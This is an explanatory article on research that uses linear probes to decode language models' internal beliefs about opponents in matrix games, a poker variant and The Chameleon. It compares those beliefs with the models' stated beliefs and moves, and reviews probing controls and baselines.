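# What language models believe about their opponents in strategic games, what they say, and how they act

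## What is a belief about an opponent, and when does it matter for play?

Language models can play strategic games through text, with a prompt that gives the rules and the moves so far and a reply that gives the model's next move. These games usually hide information the player would like to have, such as how often the opponent picks a certain action or which card the opponent holds. A good player infers what it can from the visible moves and then acts on it. A few recent studies examine both steps in language models by decoding an estimate of the hidden fact from the model's internal activity and comparing it with what the model says and does.

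Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made this comparison in repeated matrix games, a variant of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player must hide not knowing the secret word. The decoded estimates were usually more accurate than the stated ones but had only a weak effect on the model's moves. Most of the evidence on this subject comes from 2026 preprints, and from open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) with 8 to 72 billion parameters. This work requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models.

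### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for every combination of moves. Take a game in which you and one opponent each choose A or B at the same moment, with these payoffs for you:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| You play A | 7 | 2 |
| You play B | 4 | 6 |

A earns more if the opponent plays A, and B earns more if the opponent plays B, so your choice depends on what you expect. Suppose the opponent follows a mixed strategy, which means a rule that gives each action a probability, and plays A with probability *p* in every round regardless of what came before. Your expected payoffs are

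$$E[\text{A}] = 7p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 5p, \qquad E[\text{B}] = 4p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 2p.$$

A is better when 2 + 5*p* exceeds 6 − 2*p*, which happens when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

You can't see *p*, so it is a latent variable, a fact about the game that you must infer. A belief is a probability distribution over a latent variable. Your best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given your belief. If you believe the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, your best response is A, which earns 5.5 on average, compared with 4.6 for B. If you believe the probability is 0.5, your best response is B, which earns 5, compared with 4.5 for A.

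In a game like this, the belief can come from little more than counting. If the opponent has played A in seven of the last ten rounds, the raw frequency is 0.7. A Bayesian who started out thinking every value of *p* equally likely would land a little lower, at (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.67. Sobotka and colleagues drew their opponents' strategies in just this way, with every value equally likely, so the lower figure is the ideal estimate in their basic matrix games. (Strictly, the Bayesian's belief spreads over all values of *p*. But expected payoff is linear in *p*, so only the average matters for the next move.)

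The same definition covers a hidden card. In the poker variant, three players each receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20. A player who holds the 4 knows that three of the other nineteen cards are lower, so before any betting the chance that a given opponent holds a lower card is 3/19, about 16%. The player should then update that probability after each bet or fold. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in this game-theoretic sense, which requires no claim about minds, and explicitly set aside its meaning in philosophy of mind and cognitive science.

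A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by switching alone. If the game above is changed to a zero-sum game, where the opponent loses whatever you win, no pair of fixed actions is stable. If you settle on A, the opponent moves to B; you then prefer B, the opponent goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is mixed. The opponent plays A with probability 4/7, which makes you indifferent between A and B, and you play A with probability 2/7, which makes the opponent indifferent too.

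Your equilibrium strategy earns 34/7, about 4.86, against any opponent, and you need only the payoff matrix to find it. If your opponent actually plays A 70% of the time, the best response earns 5.5, so an accurate belief about this opponent can raise your payoff by about 0.64.

### When a belief is idle

An error in a belief loses points only if it changes the action. Suppose the opponent plays A with probability 0.95 and you believe the probability is 0.6. Your belief is far off, but you still play A and lose nothing. If the true probability is 0.7 and you believe 0.5, the error is smaller, but you play B and lose 0.9 points a round. Near the threshold between the two actions, even a small error can change the action, but the loss is also small. At a true probability of 0.6, the wrong action loses only 0.2 points. So the accuracy of a belief and the quality of play are different measurements,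 and one can be high while the other is low.

Some games have no threshold because one action, called dominant, is best whatever the opponent does. If the 2 in the table were a 9, A would be dominant, since it would yield 7 rather than 4 against A and 9 rather than 6 against B. A player with a dominant action can ignore the opponent. According to *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021), players also don't need precise beliefs about their opponents in the wider class of games that they can solve by repeatedly striking out actions that always do worse than some other action.

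How often does this happen? If someone draws all the payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, so that ties essentially never occur, simple counting gives the answer:

- With two actions each, either of your actions is equally likely to be the better one against the opponent's A, and the same holds independently against B. One action is dominant if it wins both comparisons. The chance is 1/4 for each of your actions, so 1/2 in total.
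- With three actions each, a given action must be the best of three against each of the opponent's three actions, which has probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. Any of your three actions could be the dominant one, and no two can be at once, so the total is 3/27, or 1/9.

These fractions are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured in experiments on language models. In general, if you have *n* actions and the opponent has *m*, the fraction is *n* × (1/*n*)^*m*, or *n*^−(*m*−1). Alon and colleagues give the same expression for random games.

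The calculation applies directly to the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, who drew each payoff uniformly between 0 and 10. In about half of their two-action games, then, the model could choose the best action without any belief about its opponent. In the sample prompt they print, for example, action A yields 4.2 or 4.4, depending on the opponent's move, and B yields 9.6 or 7.9. (The model's side plays A in some rounds of the printed history, but only because the researchers simulated both sides' earlier moves from random strategies.) They also ran some games with three actions, where a dominant action should occur only about one time in nine. Beliefs therefore matter more often in those games, and any comparison between the two sizes has to account for that.

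One half is, if anything, a low estimate of how often a player's belief about the opponent doesn't affect which action they should choose in a two-action game. If the best action changes only when the probability of the opponent playing a given action crosses 0.03, neither action is dominant, but almost any belief leads to the right choice.

Beliefs about an opponent can matter in a repeated game even if they don't in a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect, and defecting is dominant if they play only once. Das, Dube and a co-author (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter model play thirty rounds of it against five kinds of opponent. One of these was tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move. Defecting against tit-for-tat brings a gain now but punishment in the next round,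 so the best reply over a long game is to cooperate, and the model benefits from knowing which opponent it faces. A dominant action makes beliefs about the opponent irrelevant to play only if the opponent's later moves don't depend on yours, as with the fixed opponents in the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, it was also true of an opponent that chose its moves at random. By the end of its reasoning, the model identified this opponent with an accuracy of only 0.26, yet it gave the optimal action a probability of 0.87. Das, Dube and their co-author attribute this mismatch to constant defection being the safe choice for a player who is unsure. Someone who saw only the model's moves would have concluded that it understood its opponent, when it mostly did not.

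### Where the estimate sits in the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from that position and the ones before it. A layer's vector at a given token is called a hidden state. The 14-billion-parameter model above has 48 layers, and each hidden state consists of 5,120 numbers.

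After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt ends with a request for a single letter, A or B, the next token is the move. Information the model has extracted from the game's history can affect the move only if it reaches the last token's position by the final layer, so that position is a natural place to look for it.

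Sobotka and colleagues therefore recorded the model's hidden state at the last prompt token. They used intermediate layers because earlier work had found most of the high-level content there. They then trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the latent variable from the hidden state, without changing the model. The probe's estimate is the model's internal belief. To get the verbal belief, they gave the model the same game and asked it in words about the same latent variable.

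### Three answers that can disagree

Suppose the opponent in the first table actually plays A 70% of the time. A probe decodes a 0.68 probability of A from the model's hidden state, but the model says 0.5 when asked and plays B. That move fits the stated belief, while the decoded belief is close to the truth and implies a different move. In another run, the model might correctly state 0.7 and still play B.

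The action is the least informative of the three. If the model is maximising its payoff, playing B implies a belief below 4/7, which could be 0.56 or 0.02. If the game has a dominant action, the move implies nothing about the belief.

The observation-belief gap is the difference between the true latent variable and the belief recovered from the model, whether internal or verbal. The belief-action gap is the model's failure to choose the action that its own belief implies is best. A researcher who sees only the move B can't tell which gap produced it. The model may have misread the history, it may have read the history correctly but failed to see that 5.5 is more than 4.6, or it may simply favour one letter. These faults need different fixes.

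Earlier tests provided little evidence of a model's beliefs besides the action it chose. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) divided strategic reasoning into searching through outcomes, assigning values to them and forming beliefs about what is hidden, and put worked examples of these steps into the prompt. In 35 two-action games with simultaneous moves, the model chose the best response in 10 games when given a bare question, in 23 when the examples left out search, and in all 35 with the full examples. These results are good evidence about which instructions help, but much weaker evidence about what the model had worked out in the 25 games it got wrong unaided. The prompt also specified what kind of opponent the model faced, so there was no history to infer it from.

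The 35 games were also variations on seven classics, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a regime in which models are perfectly accurate on textbook games but much less accurate on newly generated ones. A model that makes the correct move in a famous game may therefore be recalling it. This is a good reason to draw payoffs at random, even if half of the resulting two-action games can be played correctly without a belief about the opponent.

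Careful experiments can reveal more about a player's beliefs without looking inside the model. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) break play into a chain from the history to a forecast of the opponent's move, then to the best response, the action and the payoff. They point out that a good payoff doesn't establish that the player inferred the opponent's beliefs, because simple regularities in the opponent's moves may be enough to earn it. They use a repeated hide-and-seek game with two actions, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider by avoiding it. Neither action is dominant, and the best response changes when the forecast probability of an opponent's move crosses exactly one half.

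In one test, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.4 what its simulated opponent actually believed GPT-5.4 would do next. Across 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7% without this information. The sample is small, but the model could clearly use good information once it had it. The test doesn't show why GPT-5.4 did worse without help. It may have failed to infer the opponent's belief from the history, or it may have inferred something useful and not used it. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining the model's hidden states with a probe that reads out an inference the model has already made, rather than making the inference itself.

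## How is a belief decoded from a model, and how do we know the probe is not doing the inference itself?

Sobotka and colleagues trained their linear probes on thousands of games in which they knew the hidden fact and the model didn't, then tested the probes on new games. A probe could estimate the fact well in these new games either because the model had worked it out and the probe only read it off, or because the model had only recorded the moves and the probe had learned to infer the fact from that record.

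The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B (the numbers before "B" give the parameter counts in billions). All three are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow requests. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that a model always gives its most probable reply. To save memory, they ran the two larger models in a quantized form, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Full-precision versions of Qwen3 gave much the same results in a later check.

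### Three games with known answers

The first game is the repeated two-action matrix game described earlier. Each trial has new payoffs, a new opponent and a history of up to 30 rounds, and the model has to choose the next move. Sobotka and colleagues probed for several things, including the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game with no history. The model has to work out the equilibrium from the payoffs in the prompt, so it is latent only in the sense that nobody states it. The researchers also probed for the opponent's type, using prompts that describe two possible opponents and leave the model to infer which one it faces. In the simplest version, each type is a stated strategy. In the sample prompt, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63.

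The second game extends Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1950 with two players, three cards and one round of betting. The extended version has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds. Each player starts with 100 chips and one private card. Players take turns to check, bet, call or fold, and bets range from 1 to 50 chips. The highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot. The latent variable is an opponent's card. Language models play all three positions, so a bet is evidence about a card only to the extent that the models bet differently with high and low cards.

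The Chameleon has four players, also all language models. Everyone sees a category, such as historical periods, and a list of 16 possible secret words. Three players learn which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if it escapes the vote, or if it loses the vote but then guesses the word. In the paper's example the secret is "industrial revolution" and the clues are Factory, Innovation, Steam and Coal. The chameleon has to infer the word, and the others have to infer who the chameleon is. The original game had too few categories, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more, and ended up with 73. (Their description gives 20 original and 54 new ones, which would make 74.)

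They divided the trials of each game into 65% for training the probe, 15% for choosing its settings and 20% for the final test:

| Game | What the trained probe predicts | Trials | Training / validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Opponent's strategy, equilibrium or opponent's type | 4,000 | 2,600 / 600 / 800 |
| Generalized Kuhn Poker | An opponent's card | 2,000 | 1,300 / 300 / 400 |
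| The Chameleon | Who the chameleon is | 1,168 | about 760 / 175 / 230 |

### From a hidden state to a probability

The probe itself is one line of algebra:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, *W* is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer, and *b* is a list of offsets. Multiplying *W* by *h* and adding *b* gives each answer a score. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities that add up to 1. If the score for "the opponent plays A" is 0.75 and the score for B is 0, the estimated probability of A is *e*^0.75/(*e*^0.75 + 1), or about 0.68. The poker probe works the same way with 20 possible answers, one for each card.

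Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to actions the opponent often plays. For an opponent that plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise, the loss is −0.7 log *ŷ*(A) − 0.3 log *ŷ*(B), which is smallest when the probe outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

Sobotka and colleagues chose which layer to read by testing probes on the validation games and keeping the layer that did best. They tried every tenth layer from 10 to 60 in the two larger models, and layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 in gpt-oss 20B. They chose the learning rate and other training settings the same way. Using the test games for these choices would have overstated the probe's performance, because the best of several layers does well partly by luck.

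The researchers kept the probe linear because a more flexible one could do more of the inference itself. They also note that, apart from a normalisation step, every transformer component that reads a hidden state begins by applying a linear map to it. So the rest of the model could, in its first operation, pick up anything a linear probe can find. Finding out whether it does requires experiments that change the hidden state.

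Decoding the secret word in The Chameleon required a different method. Sobotka and colleagues explain that secret words, unlike card numbers, have no order, and that predicting them directly would take a more complex probe. That can't be the whole reason, because the players have no meaningful order either, and an ordinary probe can decode the chameleon's identity. A simpler reason may be the lack of training examples. There are 73 categories of 16 words and 1,168 trials, so each listed word is the secret in only one trial. A probe with one row per word would have one example for learning each row, and would be tested mostly on words it hadn't seen in training.

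So for secret words, the researchers did not train a probe. A language model already has vectors for the words in its vocabulary, called embeddings. The researchers projected the hidden state onto the embeddings of the 16 candidate words, which measures how far it points in the direction of each, and normalised the scores. This readout has no adjustable weights, so it can't learn the task. But it can only find information that a middle layer stores in the same directions as the embeddings, and secret words were the only case in which the internal belief was less accurate than the verbal one.

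### Asking the same question in words

To measure the model's verbal belief about its opponent's strategy, Sobotka and colleagues asked it for the probability of each action. For a hidden card, they asked which card the opponent was most likely to have. They then took the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens for 1 to 20 and rescaled them to sum to 1, which gives a full distribution to compare with the probe's.

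The comparison favours the matrix-game probe in that it trains on 2,600 games with the right answers attached, while the model gets no practice at answering in words. Because every strategy was equally likely, the ideal estimate is closer to 0.5 than the raw frequency is. After two As in two rounds, for example, it is 0.75, not 1. A probe can learn this from its training labels, but the prompt doesn't tell the model how the researchers chose the opponents, so the model might reasonably report the raw frequency. This could explain some of the difference in accuracy between the internal and verbal beliefs, particularly when the history is short.

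### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can also memorise its training labels. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily have more weights than there are training games. Even a linear probe can then usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Testing the probe on new games exposes this, because memorised labels don't help it predict new ones.

A probe's accuracy on new games doesn't establish whether the model or the probe computed the estimate. Suppose a model did nothing with the history except store each of the opponent's last ten moves in a separate slot of the hidden state, as 1 for A and 0 for B. A linear probe with a weight of 0.1 on every slot would compute the share of As correctly, even in games it wasn't trained on, although the model had never counted the moves.

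The same doubt came up in research on language, where probing has a longer history, surveyed by Yonatan Belinkov in 2022. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They compared tagging words by part of speech with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be tagged as an adverb, for example. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

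They tested this on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer added just 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise. This is good evidence for preferring linear probes, although 71.2% on random tags is still fairly high.

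*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks don't resemble language, since a word like "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. It also objects that the best solution to a control task is a simple lookup table. Control tasks also need to be adapted for games, because long game histories almost never recur the way words do. If each game had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in the test set, so every probe would look highly selective. A useful control has to attach random labels to something that recurs.

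*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how that can work. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of thought into another run, known as patching, will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position can't help distinguish successes from failures. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In the matrix games, a comparable control could attach random labels to the round number or to the last few moves. Sobotka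 and colleagues used two other checks.

### A predictor that sees only the game

The more direct of these leaves out the language model. Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor directly on all past moves and payoffs, the payoff matrix, the round number and, when the target was the opponent's type, the descriptions of the two candidate types. They trained and tested it on the same games as the probe for Llama 3.1 70B. If this baseline predicts as well as the probe, the hidden state may hold little more than a copy of the prompt.

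For the opponent's strategy, it came close. This is expected, because estimating the strategy is mostly counting, which a linear predictor can do. An accurate internal belief about the opponent's strategy is therefore weak evidence that the model estimated anything. In both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, the best layer for the opponent's strategy was layer 10, the earliest candidate, which fits this reading.

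The probe did keep a small lead, possibly because a predictor with fixed weights can't divide by the number of rounds. For example, A is two ahead after three As and one B, and also after eleven As and nine Bs, but the ideal estimates for A are 0.67 and 0.55. A predictor that gives every round the same weight would give the same estimate for both histories. A probe on the model's hidden state wouldn't have this difficulty if the model had already worked out the share of As.

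The baseline predicted the equilibrium and the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe stayed well above chance on both. The baseline fails on the type because it is linear, and predicting the type requires multiplying the history by the descriptions of the candidates. If the first candidate plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, every A is evidence for the second type. If the two descriptions are swapped, every A is evidence for the first. But a linear predictor must give "the opponent played A in round 3" the same weight in every game, so if both orders are equally common, the best weight is zero.

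Equilibria cause a similar problem, because no fixed weight on a payoff is right for every game. In the zero-sum version of the table at the start of the previous section, raising your payoff for B against B from 6 to 8 raises the opponent's equilibrium probability of A from 0.57 to 0.67. If you exchange your two rows, the same cell holds a 2, and raising it to 4 lowers that probability from 0.57 to 0.40.

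Something nonlinear must therefore happen between the prompt and the hidden state, and Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the model itself turns the observations into the latent variable. This conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. Even an untrained deep network mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can sometimes combine thousands of these mixtures into an answer that it couldn't get from the raw inputs. Probing an untrained copy of the same model would show how much of the hidden states' advantage over the raw inputs comes from this mixing. Comparisons with random representations were already familiar in language research when Hewitt and Liang wrote, but the games study's list of additional experiments doesn't include one.

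The baseline also covers only the matrix games and only Llama 3.1 70B. In poker, large bets may well correlate with high cards, so a linear predictor given only the bets might predict the cards fairly well. Until someone runs that baseline for poker, the decoded cards are harder to interpret than the decoded types.

### Measuring how easily the answer comes out

The other check measures how much help the probe needed to find the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.32 bits at 0.8 and 3.32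 bits at 0.1.

A good probe makes the message short, but Bob can't train one before he has some labels. The method therefore charges for the training data. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all *n* labels. If block *i* ends at label *t*ᵢ and θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training up to that point, the total length is

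$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right), \qquad \text{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}.$$

Compression is the number of bits needed to send every label without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. A value of 1 means that using the hidden states did not shorten the message, and 2 means that it halved the length. A probe that needs most of the data before it becomes accurate scores badly, because the labels in the early blocks took many bits to send.

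Voita and Titov showed why this matters by repeating the tagging experiment. At ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was 93.7% accurate on the real tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. Compression was higher for the real tags, at 29.5 compared with 16.9 for the random ones. One layer up, accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, and compression was 53.1 and 9.9. They also found that compression changed little with probe size, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes to get a clear difference between real and random tags.

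Sobotka and colleagues measured compression for the simplest version of the opponent's type, using all 15 rounds of 500 games. Compression peaked at 1.85 for Llama 3.1 70B (at layer 40), 1.82 for Qwen3 32B (layer 50) and 1.20 for gpt-oss 20B (layer 20). With two possible types, encoding a label takes 1 bit without a probe, so these figures correspond to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.83 bits per label. A probe would need 0.54 bits per label if it gave the correct type a probability of about 0.69 every time, and 0.83 bits if it gave about 0.56.

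These numbers shouldn't be compared with ELMo's, which are much larger. Tagging has 45 possible labels, and the word usually determines the tag. An opponent's type stays uncertain even for a perfect Bayesian, especially in the early rounds or when the two candidate strategies are similar. The compression achievable in these games therefore has a finite maximum, which the paper doesn't give, so we can't tell from 1.85 what share of the available evidence the model has captured.

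The pattern across layers is more informative. In all three models, compression stays at about 1 in the early layers and rises well above it only in the later-middle ones. The history and the candidate strategies are in the prompt from the start, yet a probe can't extract the type until the model has done a lot of processing. This only partly answers the worry about untrained networks, because an untrained network also mixes its inputs more with depth. Sobotka and colleagues say that the peak layers agree with those they had picked by accuracy. They match exactly for gpt-oss 20B but not exactly for Llama 3.1 70B, where the search by accuracy had picked layer 60.

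An opponent's type stays the same throughout a game, so the 15 hidden states from one game all have the same label. If some of them were in an early block and the rest in a later one, the probe could save bits by detecting which game a state came from, which would inflate the figures. The paper doesn't say whether all the states from a game were kept in the same block.

A short message also doesn't show whether the model stored the answer or the probe worked it out with an easy calculation. If a model kept past moves in separate slots, as in the example above, a probe would quickly learn to average them, and the opponent's strategy would still compress well. Compression results therefore need to be read alongside the observation baseline. Only the opponent's type in the matrix games has results from both tests. It does well on each, which makes it the strongest case that the probe is reading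 something the model computed.

### Why a belief might lie along a straight line

If the type is a nonlinear function of the prompt, why should a linear probe be able to read it from a hidden state at all? Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, offer a theoretical reason, which starts from the way evidence accumulates. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, with probabilities π₁ and π₂ for each action. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the first type after *t* moves are

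$$\log\frac{P(\text{type 1}\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}{P(\text{type 2}\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)} = \log\frac{P(\text{type 1})}{P(\text{type 2})} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_1(a_s)}{\pi_2(a_s)}.$$

Each move adds a fixed amount to the log odds of the first type. With the candidate strategies from the sample prompt, an A adds log(0.28/0.63), or −0.811, and a B adds log(0.72/0.37), or 0.666. If both types are equally likely at first, the log odds start at 0. After three As and a B they are −1.77, so the first type has a probability of 15%.

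Kamel and colleagues then suppose that the model stores this total along one direction of its hidden state, so that each new piece of evidence moves the state forward or back along it. Transformers are well suited to this because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. If so, a linear probe can recover the total. The probe of Sobotka and colleagues has the right form because, with two possible answers, the difference between its two scores equals the log-odds.

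They also prove, more generally, that the probability of any future event is linear in the belief about the current state of the game, because it is an average over the possible states, weighted by that belief. In the example, the probability that the opponent plays A next is 0.15 × 0.28 + 0.85 × 0.63, or about 0.58. If a model represents its belief linearly, it needs only one more linear step to turn that belief into a prediction.

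The proof doesn't establish that models hold beliefs in this form. That is an assumption, and a model could predict just as well from a more complicated encoding. The two parts of the argument are also not fully consistent. In the proof, predicted probabilities are linear in the belief's probabilities, but the stored total is in log-odds, and the conversion between the two is nonlinear. However certain you are of the first type, the probability of A never falls below 0.28. But in the worked example, the score for the next token changes linearly with the total, which would push that probability towards zero. The linear relationship can therefore only be an approximation over a limited range.

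Their experiments used an 87-million-parameter transformer based on GPT-2. They trained it on more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, played by simulated players with randomly chosen styles, and then probed it for two quantities. The first was the rank of a hand, such as a pair or two pair, which the cards fully determine. A linear probe identified it with about 80% accuracy and a nonlinear probe with about 98%. The second was equity, a player's estimated chance of winning when the opponents' cards are unknown. For equity they used only a nonlinear probe, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimates from simulation.

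Neither result supports the theory very directly. Hand rank involves no uncertainty, and the nonlinear probe decoded it much better than the linear one did. Equity does involve uncertainty, but without a linear probe we can't tell whether it is encoded linearly. Kamel and colleagues mention probing for the log-odds of opponents' possible hands, which would be the natural test, but they don't report a result. They also found equity easiest to decode in the first few layers, and suggest that later layers discard information that isn't useful for predicting the next token. But the cards themselves may be easiest to decode in those early layers, and the nonlinear probe may be computing equity from them. They report no baseline on the visible cards that would distinguish these two explanations.

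In their worked example, the player has to tell from the tosses which of two coins with known biases is in use. This is the same problem as the simplest opponent-type game, so the compression of 1.85 in Llama 3.1 70B comes closer to testing the log-odds argument than the poker experiments do. But a linear probe could succeed there even if the model didn't keep an additive total. To check for the total, one would have to follow the decoded belief from round to round and compare each change with the one Bayes' rule requires.

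## How accurate are the decoded beliefs, and does the model say what it encodes?

Sobotka and colleagues compared internal and verbal beliefs on five targets, and the internal beliefs were more accurate on four. They also scored two baselines that ignore the particular game. The random baseline guesses uniformly among the possible answers. The majority baseline always gives the most frequent answer in the probe's training games, or the average answer if the target is a probability distribution.

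| Target | Measure | Test games | Expected score for random guessing | More accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's strategy | Total variation distance (lower is better) | 800 | 0.33 | Internal |
| Equilibrium | Total variation distance (lower is better) | 800 | 0.25 to 0.50, depending on the equilibrium | Internal |
| Opponent's card | Accuracy | 400 | 5% | Internal |
| Secret word | Accuracy | 230 | 6% | Verbal |
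| Who the chameleon is | Accuracy | 230 | 25% | Internal |

Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. With two actions, it's the difference between the two probabilities of A, so an estimate of 0.5 for an opponent who plays A 70% of the time scores 0.2. Random guessing scores 0.33 on the opponent's strategy, because two numbers drawn independently between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average. The majority baseline, which always answers 0.5, is harder to beat because it scores 0.25.

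Internal beliefs were much more accurate than both baselines. Verbal beliefs did much worse and sometimes barely improved on the majority baseline. For the equilibrium, they were less accurate than that baseline. This can happen even if the model's answer contains some information, because the majority baseline avoids extreme predictions. If the equilibrium probability of A is 0.57, an answer of 0.5 is off by 0.07, while recommending A outright counts as an answer of 1 and is off by 0.43.

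For the chameleon's identity, 25% is a low baseline. The researchers asked players who know they aren't the chameleon, and a player that rules itself out and guesses at random among the others will be right a third of the time.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the differences were significant by comparing predictors on each game. For the strategy and the equilibrium, they used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-game differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. For the other targets, they used McNemar's test, which counts only the games in which exactly one of two predictors is right. If one predictor alone were right in 40 games and the other alone in 15, that would be strong evidence of a difference, because equally accurate predictors should split those 55 games about evenly. With 230 test games, an accuracy near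 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences in The Chameleon mean little.

The secret word is the exception, with the verbal belief more accurate than the decoded one. The researchers attribute this to the untrained readout they used for it, and they may well be right. But this is also the only target for which neither the readout nor the verbal belief learned from labelled games, apart from the choice of layer. The question also suits a language model unusually well, because picking "industrial revolution" from a list of historical periods after the clues Factory and Steam is word association, which models learn from ordinary text.

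### Other models, labels and settings

Sobotka and colleagues repeated the matrix-game experiments with Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in quantized and full-precision form. They also tested base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, at the two smaller sizes (Alibaba never released a base version of the largest). Internal beliefs remained more accurate than stated ones in most cases, so instruction tuning is probably not the main cause of the gap. Larger models were not consistently better. The 32-billion-parameter model did best on average, but the ranking of the other two depended on the target.

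Changing the labels or the order of the prompt made little difference. The researchers listed the actions as B and A, then renamed them Z and Y, and the accuracies stayed similar over 600 games. In one version of poker, they replaced the card numbers with the letters A to T and multiplied the stakes. In another, they reordered the blocks of information in the prompt. Estimates of the opponent's card stayed stable in both.

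Two of the games also had versions with a realistic setting. In the matrix games, the model played the CEO of a firm choosing between two business strategies. In The Chameleon, the players were a desk of four investment analysts, one of them a rival firm's operative who had a list of possible passphrases but didn't know which was in use. Internal beliefs were again more accurate than verbal ones, except about the secret word.

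The smaller models, however, got substantially worse at inferring the opponent's strategy and the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the extra story uses up capacity these models need for the inference. Whatever the reason, their estimates of the opponent's strategy aren't very robust, since inferring it mostly requires counting and they do it less accurately when the same history is written in business language.

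None of these checks addresses the biggest difference between the two beliefs, which is that only the probe gets any training.

### How much does the probe gain from its training?

The opponent's strategy is the easiest case to work out. The probe can learn from its training games that every strategy was equally likely, which the prompt doesn't mention. Sobotka and colleagues don't calculate how much this helps the probe, but the answer follows from their description of the game.

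Suppose the model counts perfectly and reports the share of As it has seen. If the opponent plays A with probability *p*, that share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* after *n* rounds. When *p* is uniform, *p*(1 − *p*) averages 1/6. The best estimate adds one imaginary A and one imaginary B to the count before dividing. The mean squared errors are

$$\text{raw frequency: } \frac{1}{6n}, \qquad\qquad \text{best estimate: } \frac{1}{6(n+2)}.$$

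| Rounds seen | Raw frequency | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.033 |
| 15 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

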